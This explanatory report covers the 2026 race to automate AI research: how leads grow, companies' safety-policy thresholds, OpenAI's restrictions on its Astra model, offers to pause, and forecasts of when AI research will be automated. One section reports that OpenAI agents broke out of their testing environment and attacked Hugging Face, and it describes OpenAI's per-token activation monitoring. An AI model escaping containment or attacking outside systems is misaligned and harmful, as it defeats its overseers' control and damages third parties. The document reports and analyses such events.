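A lead grows only if the better model speeds up its developer's research by more than rivals can recover through copying, hiring and their own discoveries. A rough calculation suggests that the effect of a small lead was still weak in late 2026. The estimates for Anthropic put AI's progress multiplier at about 1.2 at the end of 2025 and 1.7 in October 2026, a rise of about 0.05 a month. If a company's models are two months ahead of a rival's, it might have a multiplier of 1.7 while the rival has 1.6:

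1.7 / 1.6 ≈ 1.06.

The leader would progress about 6 per cent faster and gain roughly three weeks on its rival in a year. The rival could cancel that gain by closing a little over a third of the original two-month gap.

Companies have often closed gaps much faster than that. Since early 2024, a model has typically stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the index rises less than two points in that time. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shared the lead, although METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. If the faster pace had given Anthropic a large and growing lead, that lead had not yet appeared in the public models.

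The rapid changes of leader in public scores are good evidence about past leads, but they can't rule out a hidden lead, because a developer could be increasing its lead in private while releasing only enough to stay competitive.

The same lead would matter much more if better AI raised the progress multiplier quickly. If the multiplier rose by 0.5 a month instead of 0.05, a company two months ahead could have a multiplier of 2.7 while its rival had 1.7, making it almost 60 per cent faster. Nobody knows whether or when the multiplier will rise that quickly, so each company has an incentive to automate its research first. OpenAI has set a deadline of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision.

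Revenue can protect a lead or help a rival overcome it. The company with the best model may earn more and buy more chips, but a rival with a large existing business can pay for a bigger training run. Investors may also finance a company because it is behind and could catch up.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written safety policies that set thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or, in some cases, stop. The thresholds measure different things, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

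Anthropic tied one of its thresholds to a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it outperforms human research scientists, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. OpenAI would have to strengthen security at High, and at Critical it would have to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

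OpenAI's fivefold test is much harder to meet than Anthropic's twofold one. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which combines research labour, experiments and growing training runs, researchers would have to work more than 30 times as fast to make progress five times as fast. OpenAI's models could reach its High threshold much earlier, because that threshold depends on how much they help researchers, and they might help enough without making progress much faster.

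In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI assessed its newest models against the High level of its framework. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) outlines the card and lists a threat model for self-improvement under safeguards, along with OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The threat model suggests that OpenAI already regarded self-improvement as a risk that needed safeguards, which the framework requires from High upwards.

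Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It also loses research time if it concludes that a model is too dangerous to use. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has proposed making such policies mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. That would reduce the conflict of interest, although an auditor would still need access to unreleased models and to data on the pace of research.

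### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its own work after a group of its agents broke out of their testing environment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

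The new safeguards also took compute. OpenAI now scans a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the work it covers. With the same number of chips, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to weaken safeguards even when everyone agrees they are useful.

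The clearest result came from the further restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra on 7 August. Within a week, Astra-class work lost 59 per cent of its chips, and about 85 per cent of those chips went to other models. The number of chips used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent. Together, these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the training jobs OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

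The restrictions on Astra were meant to keep a potentially dangerous model in more secure surroundings, and moving the spare chips to other models did not defeat that purpose. The 59 per cent figure is also a poor measure of lost research, since most of Astra's compute in the preceding weeks had gone on testing new safeguards. But limiting one model was a weak way to slow a company's overall research, because researchers quickly found other uses for the chips.

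In the earlier shutdown, by contrast, OpenAI closed and then restricted the service its models used for training, and total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Restricting this shared infrastructure left researchers with fewer alternatives than restricting a single model did. Any agreement to slow AI research would therefore have to cover a developer's total compute, or most of its possible uses, and not just its most capable model.

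OpenAI similarly said that discussions of the pace of progress should consider where restricted compute goes next. The evidence covers one company's reinforcement learning over a short period. It doesn't show whether the work on other models was as valuable as the Astra work it replaced, which would determine how much the restrictions slowed OpenAI down.

### Offers to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in the lead. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what would trigger and end it.

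Verification is the hardest part of this proposal. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that AI chips have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but they needed decades to build the systems and trust to do it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in an interview about the proposal, compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake.

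In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The statement did not commit their employers to slowing down in the meantime.

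Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, though progress would still seem fast. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check Anthropic's safety practices, and suggested that companies agree on common standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said they agreed, and Altman promised similar outside oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

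### Warning while racing

Critics say the companies' actions contradict these warnings. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, called fully automated AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Musk is an obvious target because he said in March that people were gradually "less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its models, then endorsed Amodei's call in September.

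On 6 September, three days after announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two posts that seem to contradict each other. One described how agents were speeding up its research. In the other, the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making a model act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Kahn called Pachocki's position circular, because Pachocki also wrote that his strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences, including against dangerous AI.

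The companies have a coherent reply. Amodei says refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic has looked for a middle way. OpenAI says automated researchers could also work on alignment and security, but that this does not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. OpenAI can also point to its summer restrictions as evidence that it will accept delays. A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone, just as a business can support a tax it would not pay voluntarily.

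The reply is weaker as a justification for any particular speed. Every company can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and if they all act on that belief, the race continues. Defensive AI may require capable models, but that doesn't mean a company must build them as fast as it can. Anthropic's June offer also committed it to little at the time, because nobody could verify that other developers had stopped.

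Amodei's September statement is easier to test, because he called for a slower pace without first requiring a verified agreement. New releases alone would not contradict him, since he expected progress to continue. If Anthropic slows down, its unreleased models should improve more slowly, and its chips should not move to other research on making models more capable.

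## When do researchers and forecasters expect AI research to be automated?

The best-known forecasts that give a date now put the automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier. The dates are hard to compare because forecasters define automation differently. A modest change in one assumed growth rate can also move a date by six months or more.

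### What counts as automated?

The easiest milestone is an AI that works as a research assistant. OpenAI calls this an "automated research intern" and said in September 2026 that it had built one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses harder tests:

- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
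- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those unrelated to AI.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark instead forecasts a frontier model that can train its own successor without human help. That could happen before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, because a model might build a slightly better successor through routine engineering while the best human researchers still had better ideas.

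The tests based on what a company would prefer are clear in principle but hard to apply, since no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to run one. Forecasts also depend on the definition used. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### From 2027 to 2032 and back

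*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading company automates coding early in 2027 and AI becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again.

The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave automation a 50 per cent chance, were somewhat later. This was because the remaining probability was spread over many later years. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 to be the group's central estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, suggested reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile.

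In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. The forecast moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The group made the change mainly because it had decided that its old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, rather than because AI progress had been disappointing.

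The new model works in three stages. The first starts from METR's time horizon, assumes that some horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and extends the trend until it reaches that horizon. It adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that later doublings come more easily. The second stage estimates how long AI then needs to match the best researchers' taste in choosing and interpreting experiments. The third compares how fast that taste improves with how fast ideas become harder to find, much as the growth law does. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses.

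During 2026 the dates came forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the same milestone:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
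| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and use the same model, but their medians differ by more than two years and their latest dates by four decades. Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar correction to the group's earlier model, and thought the resulting later date had proved more accurate.

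### One trend at two growth rates

By August the group preferred a method that doesn't use time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. It starts from the coding speed-up, *U*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that the extra speed, *U* − 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate. The waiting time is then

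months = doubling time × log₂((*U* needed − 1) / (*U* now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026 and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, until May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

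The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's second trial of open-source programmers found speed-ups of no more than about 1.2 times, though METR considered them too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about four. The same formula gives these dates:

| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Extra speed doubles every 5 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | May 2029 | August 2028 |
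| 2 times | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | September 2027 | June 2027 |

The May 2028 date depends only slightly on how an Automated Coder is defined. If it had to make programmers 32 times as fast, as the group's full model implies, instead of 20 times, the date would be three and a half months later.

Surveys are a weak basis for estimating the growth rate. The first of Anthropic's two surveys covered only some of the company's heaviest Claude Code users, and staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Growing enthusiasm would make progress look faster than it was, though exaggerating the extra speed by the same factor in both surveys would not affect the doubling time. The formula also covers only coding, so research would be automated later than the date it gives.

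### Why the dates moved in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about AI progress, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

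METR's assessment was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They then estimated the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027. The speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median run, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in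 May, the dates were later, because in most of the runs that had passed the first test, the speed-up grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it seems, because almost all of them depend on METR's assessment or other information from Anthropic. If AI's effect at Anthropic is closer to 1.3 times, as Tadepalli's accounting implies, the main reason for the revision largely disappears. The February date also relies on runs that the group considered very unlikely in August. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusion.

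The group wants AI companies to pause, and early dates make a pause look more urgent. That is a reason to examine its assumptions, but the group moved its dates later in December 2025, which is evidence that it doesn't simply choose dates that help its case. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, so the actual dates could be later even if the forecasting model is right.

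Other forecasters reacted similarly. Cotra calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called this a naive extrapolation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered the assessment strong evidence that AI would automate its own research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because that depends on how strong the feedback loop is when compute is fixed. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

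### Forecasts from inside the companies

OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It says it met its earlier goal, an AI research intern, on schedule in September 2026, which makes the 2028 date somewhat more credible. But OpenAI defined both goals and judged whether it had met the first. The 2028 date is also a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set an ambitious target to motivate staff or impress investors.

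Several months before METR's assessment, Clark's *Automating AI Research* put the chance that a frontier model could train its own successor at about 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. These figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is about 43 per cent.

Clark relied mainly on public tests. In MLE-bench, for example, agents enter 75 past machine-learning competitions, and the best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. He also noted that agents were still worse than people at training small language models to do better on a set of benchmarks. The agents' best results in April 2026 were 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions trained by people.

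Clark concluded from these results that AI can automate most or all of the engineering in AI research, and he thought most progress comes from patient engineering. He didn't expect full automation in 2027 because he thought research also needed some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. He wrote that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, current methods probably have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

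### What 25 researchers expected

People who publish forecasts of when AI research will be automated have usually thought about the subject for years, and many already take fast progress seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a more varied group in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

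Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, with models first becoming very good at coding and then gradually taking over research. They disagreed mainly about the obstacles. Staff at frontier companies mostly thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

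Field and colleagues found several reasons for this split. Company staff had watched their own models improve and had seen earlier objections fail. They also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement at work. Academics described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

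The companies' staff therefore had better information, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in optimism. Researchers in China and Europe seemed more sceptical than those in Silicon Valley, though Field and colleagues had little data on this.

The interviews are better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many hold each view. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

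Some participants named milestones that can now be checked. One PhD student doubted that current models could come up with a groundbreaking idea, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining within one or two years. About 14 months later, OpenAI's researchers said its coding agent had helped with pretraining, which fits the prediction, though OpenAI didn't report how much compute this saved.

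A researcher at a frontier company was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought was about five doublings away. Models would reach it in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in summer 2028 at the older rate of seven months. METR may be unable to confirm when they do, because its hardest tasks are shorter than 40 hours.

### Why the same evidence supports opposite forecasts

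At the July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues, participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold. In one picture, AI takes over more and more research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. In another, AI takes over just as much of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and progress levels off. The amount of work AI does could look the same in both for the first few years.

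Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. For example, models in 2025 were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress would see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software around the model and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed it.

METR's finding at Anthropic can also be read in two ways. Someone who expects an explosion can treat the doubled pace as its first stage, while a sceptic can point out that METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and that progress may slow when only vaguer work is left. Both readings are reasonable, so another year of rising scores on well-specified tasks would do little to settle the disagreement.

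Tests of harder work would be more useful. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks in AI research from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. In 2025 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that progress there might become visible only shortly before full automation. TasteVal and TASTE have since begun to test how well AI models choose experiments and ideas. Setting a whole company's research strategy is still much harder to test.

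Forecasters who agree on when AI will match human researchers can still disagree about what follows. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast under various conditions. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought this acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

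Toner and colleagues also found disagreement about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. An AI that learns new tasks from little data could spread quickly to medicine or manufacturing, while one that needs large amounts of data from each field, or months of physical trial and error, would spread more slowly. Forecasts for AI that beats top experts at everything are therefore less certain than forecasts for automated AI research. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion between the two forecasts "very rough".

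### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year. Even at Anthropic, this came true late, if at all. In May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, and the share had reached 90 per cent only by a broader count of code. Amodei had not limited his prediction to Anthropic, where people adopted AI unusually early, and it was less accurate for programmers in general. He was right about the direction, though, at a time when many people thought the claim absurd.

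If METR's best guess is correct, Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. He expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, well below the 1.7 implied for Anthropic in October. By Tadepalli's accounting, the speedup was about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt had some reason for caution after 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps including a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a much shorter time horizon.

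The *AI 2027* scenario can be checked in more detail because it contains many numerical predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on these measures was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

Such an average can hide large errors. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's February estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17 per cent as much as the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. This was a serious objection because the rest of the scenario depends on the speed-up of research. By November the group thought the speed-up was ahead of schedule, but it was using a different source of evidence.

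Revenue was also higher than in the scenario. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the largest AI company in the scenario earned $38 billion a year in September 2026. The scenario was less accurate about politics. In it, China merged its leading AI efforts into one national project by mid-2026, but AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that this had not happened.

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the results of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

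Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, which its AI agents had found, according to Live Science. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

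Forecasters have also badly overestimated the pace of progress. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The recent underestimates also come from a period when progress sped up. The most accurate forecasters may have done well only because they expected a fast trend to continue, so they could do worse if it slows.

Todd's record covers benchmark scores and revenue better than it covers research, where success is harder to measure. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.
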